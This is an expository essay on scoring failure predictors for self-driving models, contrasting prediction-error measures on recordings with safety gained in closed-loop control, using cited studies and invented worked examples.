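# Evaluating a driving failure predictor: prediction error versus the safety gained in closed-loop control

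## What a failure predictor does and the two ways to score it

Current self-driving systems contain a driving model, a learned program that uses camera images and other sensor readings to steer, brake and accelerate. Driving models make mistakes, and engineers cannot list in advance every situation that will cause one. Some developers therefore run a second program, called a failure predictor or runtime monitor, that continually estimates how likely the driving model is to fail soon. If the estimate gets high enough, the car brakes, or simpler software or a human takes over.

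There are two ways to evaluate a failure predictor. Offline evaluation, which many papers call open-loop, compares the predictor's outputs on recorded drives with the errors the driving model makes on the same recordings. Closed-loop evaluation runs the predictor and the driving model together in a simulator or a vehicle, where each action changes what the cameras see next, and counts the crashes. The two methods can give conflicting results for the same predictor. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that scored well on detection errors but poorly on simulated accidents.

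### From prediction to outcome

Suppose a car approaches a bend at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) on a country road without lane markings, and its driving model outputs ten degrees of steering where the bend needs eighteen. Such an error is plausible on a bend. In *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019) trained a version of PilotNet, an early network that turns a front-camera image into a steering angle. They found that its error grew with the curvature of the road and was worst at intersections and sharp turns, perhaps because it had no navigation data.

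The failure predictor has to detect this from the camera image or from information about the driving model's internal processing. Mohseni and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as PilotNet, to predict the steering error in degrees. Its input is a saliency map, which shows which parts of the camera image most influenced the steering output. A more recent design, *EvoEye* (2026), uses internal signals from several modules of the driving system to predict whether the car will collide within a fixed number of seconds.

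A predicted error of, say, seven degrees affects the car only if it crosses a threshold someone has chosen, which raises an alarm. The alarm triggers an intervention: the car brakes, a fallback controller (perhaps a simple program that slows down and follows the road edge) takes over, or a chime signals the human to take the wheel. Whether the car then stays on the road depends largely on the lead time, which is the time between the alarm and the failure it warns of. At 20 metres per second, two seconds of lead time leave 40 metres, enough for a hard stop on dry asphalt, while half a second leaves ten metres, which is too short.

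The chain thus runs from driving model to failure predictor, threshold, alarm, intervention and outcome. Offline scores test it only as far as the alarm. Some grade the predictor's raw output, before a threshold is applied, and others grade the alarms. None tests the intervention, because no intervention takes place on a recording. A closed-loop score covers the whole chain at once, so if the car still leaves the road, you can't tell from the crash count alone whether the predictor missed the bend, the alarm came late or the braking was too weak.

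A recording may contain no crash, so offline evaluation also needs a failure label, which is a rule for deciding which recorded moments count as failures. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a network that predicts steering angles always makes some error. Somebody must therefore decide how much error counts as a failure. Mohseni and colleagues set the threshold at five degrees, while *EvoEye* uses collisions. An eight-degree error at walking pace in an empty car park is a failure under the five-degree label but not under the collision label.

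### The standard scores

For a predictor that outputs the size of an error, the natural score is the mean absolute error. At each of *n* recorded moments, take the gap between the predicted error *p* and the driving model's actual error *e*, ignore its sign, and average:

MAE = (|*p*₁ − *e*₁| + … + |*p*ₙ − *e*ₙ|) / *n*

Suppose the predictor outputs 2, 4 and 12 degrees at three moments, and the actual errors are 3, 6 and 20 degrees. The gaps are 1, 2 and 8, and the mean absolute error is about 3.7 degrees. Now set both the failure label and the alarm threshold at five degrees. The moment with the gap of 2 becomes a missed failure (4 predicted, 6 actual), while the moment with the gap of 8 becomes a correct alarm, since 12 and 20 are both above five. So a small mean absolute error is no guarantee of good alarms. (Papers also use the same term for the driving model's own average steering error.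 Mohseni and colleagues report both, and it is worth checking which of the two a figure refers to.)

The remaining scores are calculated from counts. The example below uses invented numbers for one failure predictor at three alarm thresholds, tested on 1,000 recorded moments, 50 labeled as failures and 950 as safe.

| Alarm threshold | Alarms on the 50 failures | Alarms on the 950 safe moments | Recall | False-alarm rate (per safe moment) | Precision |
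|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 20 | 19 | 40% | 2% | 51% |
| Middle | 40 | 95 | 80% | 10% | 30% |
| Low | 48 | 380 | 96% | 40% | 11% |

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of failures for which the predictor raised an alarm, 40 of 50 at the middle threshold. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe moments for which it raised one, 95 of 950. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, 40 of 135. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-alarm rate, and here it also lowers precision.

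Precision also depends on how common failures are, which the predictor cannot affect. If the same 950 safe moments came with 5 failures instead of 50, the middle threshold would yield 4 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Precision would fall from 30% to 4%, even though recall and the false-alarm rate stayed the same. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide. At the middle threshold, the predictor classifies 895 of the original 1,000 moments correctly, while a program that never raised an alarm would classify 950 correctly.

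To compare predictors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. This plot is the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and the area under it is the score. Joining the three points in the table to the corners of the plot with straight lines gives an area of about 0.90. This is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher output than a randomly chosen safe moment; guessing would give 0.5. The area includes thresholds nobody would use in a car, such as one that would trigger alarms in 40% of safe moments. Ferreira and colleagues list alternatives, including recall at the threshold where 95% of safe inputs pass without an alarm, which would be roughly 55% for the invented predictor.

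A false-alarm rate depends on the unit used to count it. If each moment in the table is one second long, a rate of 10% per safe moment comes to about 120 alarm seconds in a safe twenty-minute drive, and the false-alarm rate per safe trip would be close to 100%. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) deals with this by counting windows of frames. An alarm is correct only if it falls in a window that ends a set reaction period before the misbehaviour, and further alarms have no effect while the car is recovering from the first. An alarm that sounds as the car is already leaving the lane therefore doesn't count towards recall.

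### Why a recording cannot show what an intervention would have done

The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines offline evaluation as evaluation in which the model's actions do not affect future states, and it acknowledges that the method is cheap and repeatable. The robotaxi company Waymo, in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), compares it to stepping into a video replay, where the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions".

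A recording can't show the effect of an intervention, because that requires comparing what happens with the intervention and without it, and a recording contains only one of the two. In the bend example, if a human was driving when the car made the recording, the evaluator feeds each frame to the driving model and compares its steering with the human's. The model is eight degrees off at the bend, but the human steered the car around it, so the next frame shows the car in the middle of the road. The recording therefore yields a steering error but no crash. It also has no frames of the car braking after an alarm, so it doesn't show whether the van behind would have stopped in time. If the driving model had been in control and gone off the road, the recording would contain the crash, but still not what would have happened if the car had braked.

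An evaluator can assume what would have happened in the run that wasn't observed, for instance that every correct alarm prevents its failure, or can simulate that run. *BranchDrive* (2026) is a dataset built for such comparisons. It holds the route, scenario, random seed and branch point fixed and varies only what the car does from there. The corresponding method for a failure predictor is paired runs, which simulate the same scenario with and without the predictor, all else held fixed. Ferreira and colleagues describe simulator studies that use paired runs to count avoided misbehaviours and unnecessary interventions. An evaluator can use these counts to work out the safety gain, which is the harm removed by adding the predictor and its intervention, and the availability loss, which is the driving performance lost by adding them.

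Small errors also accumulate. *LaWanle* (2026) describes how a driving model that has learned by copying humans compounds its mistakes once it leaves the states the human driver visited: a slightly wrong steering angle puts the car in a slightly wrong position, the view from there is less familiar, and the next angle is worse. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes offline from closed-loop testing by whether the test situations come from the expert's driving or the model's own. A failure predictor is also exposed to this drift, because after a burst of braking its inputs come from a car that is slower than any in the recordings and perhaps positioned differently.

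Some evaluations fall between the two methods. *DriveE2E* (2025) sorts evaluations by who controls the other traffic and where the car's camera views come from. In offline evaluation both come from the log, while in typical closed-loop evaluation software drives the other vehicles and a simulator renders the views. *DriveE2E* is a hybrid that combines rendered views with replayed traffic, so its car can leave the recorded path, but the vehicles behind it will not brake in response. NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark, is closer to offline evaluation. It simulates each plan separately, and although its second version adds views rendered near the human driver's path, the driving model never receives a view that its own plan produced.

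### Switching to a simpler controller

The idea of letting a simple, trusted program overrule a better but less trusted one predates today's self-driving cars. It is usually traced to the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) described the architecture, and *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) demonstrated it on a machine for making semiconductors.

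At the time, factories kept outdated control software because a faulty upgrade could stop the plant. The standard protection was to have several computers vote, but this didn't make upgrades safe. Upgrading a minority of the computers had no effect, and upgrading the majority made the system fail if the new code had a bug. Simplex instead allows controllers to behave differently as long as each meets the same safety requirements, and it keeps a trusted one ready to take over. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a computer keeps balanced upright. They invited audience members to put arbitrary bugs into the control software and reported that the changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

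Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, apply the scheme to a small rover driven by a neural network. They use a high-performance controller without safety guarantees (the driving model), a simple safe controller (the fallback controller), and a safety monitor that decides which of the two is in charge (the failure predictor). The monitor has to switch while the safe controller can still recover. Engineers can calculate the states from which recovery is certain for a pendulum, but the rover's possible hazards are hard to put into equations, so Nesti and colleagues set limits on its speed and its distance to obstacles.

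Companies now build related arrangements into cars. Waymo runs a separate safety system that checks every trajectory its driving software proposes, and NVIDIA pairs a learned driving system with a classical safety stack in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Cars that drive by camera often lack the fallback controller that Simplex requires. Ferreira and colleagues note that it is hard to design a simple controller that does not rely on learned perception. The default interventions are therefore to hand control to a human or to brake hard. Even when the alarm is correct, handing over control is hazardous if the reaction has to be fast, and braking hard may be unsafe on a highway.

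### Three views of what to measure

Researchers and engineers judge failure predictors in three ways, each suited to a different person. The narrowest is to score the predictions on recordings. This suits a model developer comparing two designs, because any difference in score then comes from the predictors and not from the brakes. The second is to estimate the safety gain from recordings by assuming what each alarm would have prevented. Mohseni and colleagues do this in its simplest form when they treat recall as the safety gained by alerting the driver. This method would appeal to a supplier choosing a threshold, who has to weigh avoided failures against false alarms at many settings and cannot simulate them all. The most demanding is to measure the safety gain in closed loop. A safety assessor advising a road authority on whether to approve the vehicle would ask for this, because the approval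 covers the whole car, including its interventions.

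## The case for scoring the prediction itself

When a developer scores two failure predictors on the same recordings, any difference in score comes from the predictors. In a simulator, a good predictor connected to weak brakes can avoid fewer crashes than a mediocre one connected to strong brakes, so a developer who went by the crash count would keep the worse predictor.

Scoring the predictor on its own lets researchers settle narrow questions. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, asked whether a failure predictor needs access to the driving model's internal signals. They used VAD, a driving model that plans a path three seconds ahead, and about 5,000 moments from nuScenes, a public dataset of real drives. A moment counted as a failure if the planned path was on average more than two metres from the human driver's. A predictor that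 used VAD's internal signals reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.868. A simpler predictor, which used only the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path, reached 0.924, and adding the internal signals did not improve it (0.917). The test is partly circular, because the planned path is also used to define failure. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated it with labels that depend on nearby road users and the edge of the road, which were not among the simpler predictor's inputs. The internal signals still gave no measurable advantage. Detecting differences this small in simulation would probably require a great many crashes.

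Offline evaluation also saves simulation time. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, computed 15.7 million scores on 380,717 recorded images in 11.5 days, or about forty scores per image. Testing forty predictors in closed loop would have required repeating about seventy simulated drives for each one. Anyone with the recorded images can also rerun the comparison years later and add a new predictor.

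Finally, recordings can come from real cameras on real roads, with glare, dirt and worn markings that a simulator only imitates. But real recordings contain hardly any crashes, so the failure label is usually an error in the driving model's output. Such errors correspond only weakly to crashes.

### Predicting the steering error

Mohseni and colleagues provided an early and very plain example in 2019, when they trained a network to predict PilotNet's steering errors from saliency maps. PilotNet has five convolutional layers that pick out visual patterns and three more that turn those patterns into a steering angle. They trained it on 54,000 samples from a single front camera.

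Mohseni and colleagues made the saliency maps with VisualBackProp, which works backwards through PilotNet's layers. They had to copy PilotNet's convolutional layers into the second network to get its training started. They used a weakly trained PilotNet to produce the maps and the errors, because a highly accurate driving model would have supplied few large errors to learn from. The results therefore come from a driving model that fails more often than any that would be used in a real car.

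Their first score was the mean absolute error of the predicted steering errors, which they plotted by steering angle instead of giving a single figure. The network trained on saliency maps had a lower error than an identical network trained on the camera images. The saliency-map network predicted better on slight bends than on sharp ones.

The second score is called "safety gained". Its five-degree failure label comes from Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), who measured safety under a fixed budget of manual driving.

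| Steering angle | "Safety gained" with saliency maps | "Safety gained" with camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

These percentages are recall. In the top row, the predictor flagged 42% of the frames on which PilotNet was more than five degrees off. The frames were recorded, so no driver took the wheel and no car changed course in response. The predictor also estimates the error on the current frame, so the alarm comes at the same moment as the error, not before it.

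The table doesn't report false alarms, so a program that raised an alarm on every frame would score 100% in all three rows. From recall alone, you can't tell whether the gap between 42% and 18% means that saliency maps are more informative than camera images or that the network using the maps tends to output larger numbers and so crosses the threshold more often.

The predicted errors were least accurate on sharp turns, yet recall was highest there. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that this could be because PilotNet itself did so badly on those turns. If most frames in a sharp turn are failures, a predictor that outputs a large error whenever the road bends sharply will catch most of them, even if it cannot tell a good steering angle from a bad one. Advani and colleagues found the same effect in VAD. They counted a moment as a failure if the planned path ended pointing more than ten degrees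 away from the human's. The best predictors reached an area of about 0.92, but the navigation command alone gave 0.795, and on strongly curved paths every predictor was close to guessing, so most of the high overall score came from telling turns from straight driving.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, studied saliency maps for three driving models that plan a path from six cameras. They summarised each map in three numbers that measure how far the model relies on a few spots in the images or on a single camera. On nuScenes recordings, these numbers achieved an area under the ROC curve of about 0.77 for predicting whether the planned path would run into an obstacle. Their rank correlation with the path error was only about 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect ordering. Still, the tenth of moments with the highest predicted error contained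 about 40% of the tenth with the highest actual error, four times what random picking would find.

Making one such map took three to twenty-one minutes, depending on the driving model. That is too slow for any car to use, and a closed-loop test would be nearly impossible. Yang and colleagues could use recordings to find out whether the method was worth speeding up.

### How a lower error can go with a worse predictor

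The mean absolute error has a more basic problem, which an invented example shows. Suppose the driving model's steering is 1 degree off on 950 of 1,000 frames and 10 degrees off on the other 50. An error above 5 degrees counts as a failure, and a predicted error above 5 degrees raises the alarm. Predictor A predicts an error of 1 degree on every frame, while Predictor B predicts 3 degrees on the good frames and 8 degrees on the bad ones.

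| | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap on each of the 950 good frames | 0° | 2° |
| Gap on each of the 50 bad frames | 9° | 2° |
| Mean absolute error | 450 / 1,000 = 0.45° | 2,000 / 1,000 = 2.0° |
| Recall at five degrees | 0% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate (per safe frame) | 0% | 0% |

Predictor A has less than a quarter of Predictor B's error, yet it is useless for separating good frames from bad ones, which B does perfectly. The error is averaged over all frames, and only 5% of them are bad, so even a gap of nine degrees on each bad frame adds little to the average.

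Training can also produce a predictor like A. The constant output with the lowest mean absolute error is the median of the actual errors, which here is 1 degree, so a network trained to minimise this score would end up as predictor A if it learned nothing from its images. Squaring the gaps before averaging gives large misses more weight, but in this example it puts B only slightly ahead, with a score of 4.0 against 4.05 for A.

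Defenders of offline evaluation can reasonably reply that this only calls for a different offline score. Recall and the false-alarm rate show that B is the better predictor, as does the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. Most later studies score alarms this way, and these scores are enough to choose between A and B.

However, classification scores discard information. With the label threshold fixed at five degrees, errors of 6 and 60 degrees count the same. Counting by frame also hides how failures are grouped. At ten frames per second, the 50 bad frames could be a single five-second bend or fifty separate lapses. A recall of 80% could then mean that the predictor flagged most of the bend or that it missed ten lapses. A frame count also doesn't distinguish an alarm early in the bend from one that comes as the car reaches the verge.

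### Giving credit only for early alarms

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) uses windows of frames to deal with both the counting and the timing. Its predictor, SelfOracle, uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder learned only from images of normal driving, so it rebuilds unfamiliar scenes badly, and a large rebuilding error sets off the alarm. The researchers set the threshold by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate. For a rate of 5%, the threshold is the error that 5% of normal frames should exceed.

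Testing SelfOracle required failures to predict, and the public driving datasets contained no crashes. The researchers therefore ran three driving models on three tracks in a simulator, adding night, rain, snow and fog, and recorded 72 simulations in which the cars crashed and left the road. SelfOracle scored the frames afterwards and did not influence the driving, so the evaluation was offline. Because the recordings came from a simulator, it lacked the advantage of real camera images.

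The failure label works backwards from each crash, at 10 to 12 frames per second:

- The last 50 frames before the crash, more than four seconds, are the reaction period, which the researchers reserved for countermeasures.
- The 30 frames before that, about three seconds, form the window in which an alarm counts as correct.
- The 60 frames after the crash, more than five seconds, are the healing period, in which the car gets back on the road. These frames do not count.
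- The remaining driving splits into normal windows of 30 frames, and an alarm in one of these is false.

With its threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the best version of SelfOracle raised an alarm in 405 of the 526 windows that preceded a crash or a departure from the road, a recall of 77%. It also raised false alarms in 1,027 of 8,649 normal windows, a rate of 12%, and only 28% of its alarms were correct. Many of the normal windows had bad weather, and the false-alarm rate was 4.6% in conditions like those in the training data. The paper's introduction pairs the 77% recall with a false-alarm rate of 1%, which does not match its results table. DeepRoad, an earlier method, had a recall of 33% at a false-alarm rate slightly below SelfOracle's 12%.

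The scores hardly fell when the researchers asked for alarms about six seconds ahead. They suspected that their simulator was partly responsible, because its weather worsened gradually and the images looked unusual long before anything went wrong. SelfOracle may partly have been detecting bad weather, which often ended in a crash in these simulations.

Grewal and colleagues used the same simulator in 2024, with 265 failures. Some happened in bad weather, and others in sunshine to driving models with deliberately introduced faults. A predictor that only recognises bad weather should miss the failures in sunshine. The researchers tested two ways of measuring a driving model's uncertainty. A deep ensemble trains several copies of the driving model from different random starting points and treats disagreement between their steering angles as a sign of possible failure. Monte Carlo dropout runs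 one network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off and measures how much the steering angle varies.

For each failure, they checked for an alarm in a short window one, two or three seconds beforehand. Previous research had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the simulator's speed of 30 miles per hour. The comparison included SelfOracle and ThirdEye, a 2022 predictor based on the driving model's attention maps. The figures below are averages across the types of failure.

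| Predictor | Recall 1 s ahead | Recall 2 s ahead | Recall 3 s ahead | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |

The five predictors have similar recall one second ahead. At three seconds, SelfOracle's recall is well below the others', and it drops to 41% for the driving models with faults. A developer who looked only at the one-second results could easily pick a predictor whose warnings come too late.

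Grewal and colleagues ranked the predictors by *F*₃ = 10*PR* / (9*P* + *R*), which combines precision *P* and recall *R* but gives recall much more weight. The large ensemble scored 94%, SelfOracle 75% and ThirdEye 66%. They chose this weighting because a missed failure is worse than a false alarm. That is surely true, but how much worse depends on how the car responds to an alarm, and the cars in this evaluation did not respond to alarms.

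The near-perfect results for the ensembles call for some caution. Grewal and colleagues report each predictor at the threshold that worked best for it on these same failures, which a developer could not know in advance. The paper is also unclear about where the false alarms come from. Its description of the method takes them from runs in normal sunny conditions, but its discussion of the results refers to precision in abnormal conditions. If they came from the sunny runs, a precision of 96% is weak evidence of how often the ensemble would raise an alarm during safe driving in the rain.

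### Fixing the threshold in advance

Liang, Lou and colleagues (*SRP*, October 2026) show how much the choice of threshold can matter. They tested a predictor that reads a driving model's internal representations of other road users, its own car and the map. Three recent driving models drove 220 routes in the CARLA simulator. Failures were collisions, red-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. An alarm counted if it came within the two seconds before a failure.

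Unlike SelfOracle's label, this one has no reaction period, so even an alarm 0.05 seconds before impact counts towards recall. Liang and colleagues compensate with a second score, the penalised lead time, which is the average lead time over all failures, counting each missed failure as zero. If a predictor catches one failure 1.6 seconds ahead and misses another, its penalised lead time is 0.8 seconds.

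They compared their predictor, SRP, with one called temporal consistency, which measures how abruptly the planned path and the controls change from one moment to the next. These are the results for a driving model called DriveTransformer:

| | SRP | Temporal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.833 | 0.715 |
| Recall per failure, threshold chosen on the test routes | 49.7% | 50.5% |
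| Penalised lead time, same threshold | 0.70 s | 0.63 s |
| Recall per failure, threshold fixed beforehand | 43.7% | 60.1% |
| Penalised lead time, same threshold | 0.62 s | 0.71 s |

SRP has a clearly better area under the curve than temporal consistency. But with a threshold fixed on separate routes, as it would have to be in a real car, SRP catches fewer failures, gives less warning, and raises more false alarms (5.2% of safe frames, against 4.3%). SRP stayed ahead on the other two driving models. There were only 44 test routes, each with at most one failure that counted, so a handful of routes could change these percentages noticeably. Even so, I would not expect the area under the curve to reliably show which predictor gives more useful warnings.

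Liang and colleagues aimed for false alarms on at most 5% of safe frames, and *EvoEye*, which uses SelfOracle for comparison, sets its thresholds at 1% and 5%. *BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts false alarms per hour, which makes more sense to a driver. Its benchmark contains 162 hours of real everyday driving by 150 people whose cars have driver assistance, and the task is to predict that the driver will take back control within the next three seconds. A takeover isn't always a failure, as the driver may want to leave the motorway. At one false alarm per hour, the best predictor caught only 28% of takeovers.

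When Wang and colleagues withheld the brake, accelerator and steering inputs, and ended each recording at least a second before the driver acted, recall fell to 2% at most. The predictor had mainly been detecting takeovers that were already under way. The researchers could find this out only because they could remove one input at a time from their recordings.

The SelfOracle researchers and Grewal and colleagues both left automatic countermeasures to future work, and Liang and colleagues write that responses to alarms need separate validation. Low recall is still conclusive, because an intervention cannot respond to a failure the predictor misses. If a predictor catches 2% of the events at a false-alarm rate drivers would tolerate, its developer can reject it on the recordings alone, before anyone builds a fallback controller.

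## The case for estimating the safety gain from recorded drives

A supplier can use a budget curve to estimate from recordings how much driving a human would have to do and how many failures would be left. Recall and the false-alarm rate don't measure either. To draw the curve, the evaluator ranks the recorded moments by the predictor's output, assigns the riskiest ones to an imaginary human driver up to a fixed share of driving time, and counts the failures among the moments left to the driving model. The evaluator repeats this for every share from 0 to 100%.

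In an invented recording of 1,000 moments, the driving model fails on 200. With a manual-driving budget of 25%, the predictor hands over 250 moments to a human, and 120 of them are failures. The evaluator assumes that the human would have avoided all 120, so 80 failures remain. Handing over 250 moments at regular intervals would catch about 50 failures and leave 150. For the same amount of human driving, the predictor leaves about half as many failures.

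### An early budget curve from Swiss roads

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, tested this idea on about 150,000 driving sequences recorded in Switzerland. Their driving model received four images, taken a quarter of a second apart by a roof-mounted camera, and the car's recent speeds and steering angles. The steering angles and speeds it output differed from the human driver's by an average of 3.66 degrees and 0.15 metres per second.

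The researchers split the recordings into three equal parts. They trained the driving model on the first part and the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. A driving model makes unusually few errors on the drives it learned from, so a predictor trained on those drives would learn from too few failures. The predictor also had to be tested on unseen drives, because it too would make unusually few errors on the drives it learned from.

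A moment counted as hazardous if the driving model's steering or speed differed too much from the human's at any point in the next two seconds, a window meant to give the driver time to react. Hecker and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of three limits: 5 degrees or 2 km/h, 7 degrees or 3 km/h, and 10 degrees or 5 km/h. Because the system samples every quarter of a second, one brief error can make nine consecutive moments count as hazardous.

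They compared the predictor with two other ways of spending the same amount of manual driving. One handed over control at regular intervals. The other used Monte Carlo dropout and handed over when the driving model's output was most uncertain. The predictor did better than both. These are its reported safety gains over regular handover:

| Share of manual driving | Limit 5° or 2 km/h | Limit 7° or 3 km/h | Limit 10° or 5 km/h |
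|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +6.9% | +23.1% | +52.5% |
| 25% | +19.0% | +64.7% | +153.7% |
| 40% | +34.9% | +116.2% | +349.9% |

### What a gain of 349.9% means

Hecker and colleagues don't define how they calculated these percentages. The percentages can't have their obvious meaning, that the predictor removed that many more failures than regular handover did. Regular handover with 40% manual driving removes about 40% of the failures, and 349.9% more than that would be 180% of them.

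The figures do make sense as a comparison of the failures left. Regular handover leaves about 60%. If this is 4.499 times what the predictor leaves, the predictor leaves about 13%. This reading is an inference, but it gives possible values for every entry in the table:

| Share of manual driving | Failures left, regular handover | Predictor, 5° or 2 km/h | Predictor, 7° or 3 km/h | Predictor, 10° or 5 km/h |
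|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| 25% | 75% | 63% | 46% | 30% |
| 40% | 60% | 44% | 28% | 13% |

If the inference is right, the driving model drives for the same amount of time under both schemes, so a gain of 349.9% means that it fails about 4.5 times less often per hour of automated driving.

The reported gain is also misleading to compare across columns, because it grows without limit as the share of failures left approaches zero. Going from 28% left to 13% left triples the gain, and a predictor that left 1% would score +5,900%. The share of failures left is easier to interpret, and the estimate in this form is quite encouraging, since 30% of the large deviations would remain with a human driving a quarter of the time.

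### The best any predictor could do

Even a perfect predictor can't remove every failure on a small budget. Let *p* be the share of moments that are hazardous and *b* the share that the human can drive. Out of *N* moments, *pN* are hazardous and the human takes *bN*. At best, every moment handed over is hazardous until there are none left, so the human takes either *bN* or *pN* hazardous moments, whichever is smaller. Dividing by *pN* gives the ceiling:

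largest share of failures removed = min(1, *b*/*p*)

In the invented recording, *p* is 20%. A budget of 10% can remove at most half of the failures, and a budget of 20% could remove all of them. The predictor above removed only 60% with a budget of 25%, so it missed the other 40% because it ranked them badly, not because there was too little human time.

The ceiling matters for the Swiss results because more moments count as hazardous under a stricter limit. Hecker and colleagues noticed that their gains were smallest under the strictest limit, and suggested that noise in the recorded steering and speed was the cause. A lower ceiling could also contribute. If the reading above is correct, the predictor removed about 37% of the failures under that limit with 25% manual driving. If 60% of the moments were hazardous, a perfect predictor would have removed only 42%, so the result would be close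 to the best possible. If 40% were hazardous, the ceiling would be 62.5% and the same result would be mediocre.

The reported gains put an upper bound on the share of moments that were hazardous. Under the loosest limit, the predictor removed about 41% of the failures with a budget of 10%. That is possible only if *b*/*p* is at least 0.41, so at most 24% of the moments were hazardous. Under the strictest limit, the same calculation gives at most 63%, which is too wide a range to tell how good the predictor was.

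### The same curve in selective prediction

Machine learning researchers call this problem selective prediction, in which a program may decline to answer when it is unsure. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, risk is how often those answers are wrong, and a risk-coverage curve plots one against the other. A manual-driving budget of 25% corresponds to a coverage of 75%.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, express the ceiling as the best accuracy a program can reach at coverage *c*. If the program is right on a share *a* of all cases, that accuracy is 100% when *c* is at most *a*, and *a*/*c* when *c* is larger. Substituting 1 − *p* for *a* and 1 − *b* for *c* gives the same limit as before, with failures on at least *p* − *b* of all moments, or a share 1 − *b*/*p* of the original failures.

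They also analyse why real programs fall short of this limit. Some errors can't be predicted from the input, such as those at intersections in the Swiss data. The driving model did badly there partly because it had no route to follow. The predictor had no route either, so it could recognise an intersection but couldn't know whether the human was about to turn. Other causes are a weak underlying model, bad ranking, small test sets and changed conditions.

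Adjusting the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies is a common remedy, but it helps little. If the adjustment raises every 40% prediction to 60% without changing the order of the predictions, the riskiest quarter still contains the same moments.

Two definitions of risk are easy to confuse. Selective risk is the failure rate among the cases kept, while generalized risk is the failures kept as a share of all cases (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). In the invented recording, selective risk is 80 out of 750, or 10.7%, and generalized risk is 80 out of 1,000, or 8%. The budget curve follows generalized risk. Researchers usually summarise a whole curve by averaging selective risk, but Traub and colleagues showed that this gives too much weight to failures the predictor rated as very safe. When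 they averaged generalized risk instead, the ranking of methods changed substantially on five of their six datasets.

*Shifts* (2021), a collection of datasets that includes vehicle motion prediction, uses an established variant called the error-retention curve, which needs no failure label. The evaluator replaces the most uncertain predictions with the correct answers and plots the average error that remains. Larger errors therefore count for more, unlike in a count of failures. *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023) added the best possible curve to this plot by ranking the predictions by their true errors.

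An evaluator can also use whole journeys instead of moments as the unit of evaluation. *GroundControl* (2026) does this for software agents that navigate an environment, so a long failure counts once instead of once for every moment it lasts.

### Budgets in recent driving research

Recent driving papers use several related curves. Advani and colleagues applied one to LaneSegNet, a network that maps nearby lanes from camera images. They counted a frame as a failure if the mapped lanes were more than half a metre off on average. The selective risk, which is the share of remaining frames that were failures, was 32.9% when the predictor rejected the riskiest 20% of frames and 23.5% when it rejected 40%. The failures left made up 26% and 14% of all frames, so doubling the share rejected nearly halved them.

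The curve also shows that a small improvement in an abstract score can have little practical effect. Combining this predictor with another that uses LaneSegNet's internal signals raised the area under the ROC curve by 0.007. With 40% of frames rejected, the combination lowered the failure rate among the remaining frames from 23.5% to 22.9%, or about 16 fewer failures in 4,439 frames.

Other researchers limit calls to a slower, more capable program rather than to a human. In *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a simulated car consult a large model in the cloud when better information is likely to improve its planned path. Compared with calling at fixed intervals, which corresponds to Hecker and colleagues' regular handover, this halved unnecessary calls and raised the rate of successful journeys by more than 6%.

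Ranking moments by risk alone ignores whether a human could prevent the failure. Suppose one moment has a 60% chance of failure, but a human could prevent the failure only one time in ten. Another has a 30% chance, and a human could prevent it nine times in ten. Handing control to the human prevents 0.06 failures on average at the first moment and 0.27 at the second. A budget curve still gives more credit for handing over at the first, because it treats every failure as preventable.

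### The assumptions behind the estimate

Guerin and colleagues offer a way to make such assumptions explicit. The evaluator chooses a rule that gives each recorded moment a safety score, and the safety gain is how much the predictor raises the average score. The budget curve amounts to a simple rule that scores a moment 0 if the driving model fails without an alarm and 1 otherwise. Under this rule, the invented recording has a safety gain of 0.12 and a remaining hazard of 0.08.

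This rule assumes that the human takes over at once and never errs, and that a handover does no harm. Applying it to a recording also assumes that a handover would not change the later frames.

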